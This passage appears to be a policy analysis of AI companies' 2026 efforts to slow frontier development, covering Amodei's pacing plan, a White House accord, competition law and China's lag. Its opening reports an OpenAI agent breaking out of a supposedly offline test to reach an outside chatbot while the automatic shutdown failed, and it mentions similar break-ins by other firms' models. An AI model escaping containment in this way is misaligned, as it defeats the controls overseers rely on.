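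OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when an agent in a supposedly offline test found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences by attacking them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It resumed on 1 October. No rival publicly paused at the same time. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by Google's and Meta's models that year, but no pause by either company.

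The companies did pause, but mostly without coordinating with one another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company that pauses only after its own accident does nothing to prevent one at a competitor.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian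 states.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also take in evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call for a slowdown. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities would achieve much less than slowing research, because a model that a company uses only internally can still speed up its research.

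In late November Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no accident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead. Delaying training is a signal that requires more sacrifice than publishing an essay. But a company that worked twice as fast as the year before and stopped for six weeks would still get about three-quarters more done than in the previous year.

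Amodei's theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that safety practices spread from one company to others, which he calls a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits the theory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so pulls its competitors along in both races. He adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have secrets to protect.

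Any agreed pace of AI development also has to be measured. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which California's AI safety law starts to apply, and some of those models advanced the frontier. A limit based on computing power would therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to control. Regulators would have to measure what models can do, which requires access to models that companies haven't released.

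### A joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could act together quickly on 5 December, when they jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and added safeguards meant to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

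Silence works here only if both companies keep it, since either could have made the other's restraint pointless by publishing. Each had some reason to publish, because the first to do so would have gotten the credit. But neither had to give up a product or a customer, and the government also wanted silence, so this was an easy test of their restraint. Two companies reaching such results at about the same time also suggests that a third could, and their statement doesn't bind it.

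### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a pact between competitors to limit output as one of the plainest violations, and an agreement to delay new models looks a lot like such a pact. Good motives may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court answered that the law does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful.

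Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Without that support, a company can still lawfully decide on its own to slow down and say so, as Anthropic did. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and they can usually write common safety standards, provided they don't use them as a cover for fixing prices or release dates. Congress can require steps that the companies may not legally agree on among themselves. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence against competition claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic.

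The objection is therefore strong against a private pact to slow down and weak against most other measures. It is weak against the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed with Donald Trump on 29 September, because the accord sets no limit on speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

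### Incumbents and outsiders

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. A freeze benefits whichever company is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the danger, but a government that followed this advice would create a monopoly, which competition law exists to prevent.

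A rule's effect on competition depends more on its design than on its author's motives. A slowdown that applies only to the most capable models restrains the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up, while expensive paperwork for everyone holds back smaller companies and helps the leaders stay ahead. Enforcement matters too, because a large company can afford to satisfy the letter of a rule. The blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy.

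A company that stays out of the accord is a problem only if it is close to the frontier. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. That probably matters little for now, because Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks they dominate the frontier so much that the others will struggle to catch them.

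Chinese companies are the outsiders that matter most, and Mathur puts them generally six to 12 months behind. Suppose a Chinese company is nine months behind and keeps up its pace while the American leaders drop to half speed. It catches up after 18 months, during which the leaders make nine months' progress and gain nine months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, it catches up after 36 months, and the leaders again gain nine. However they spread the slowdown, they can't gain more time than their original lead.

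Amodei hopes a slowdown would give an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead over China. A follower that relies on copying would slow down when the leaders did, which helps somewhat. Otherwise the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well, and he wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs tighter limits on chips for China, measures against training on American models' output without permission, and talks with Beijing. China's state-run Global Times answered that the plan used "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. Trump also rejected the slowdown.
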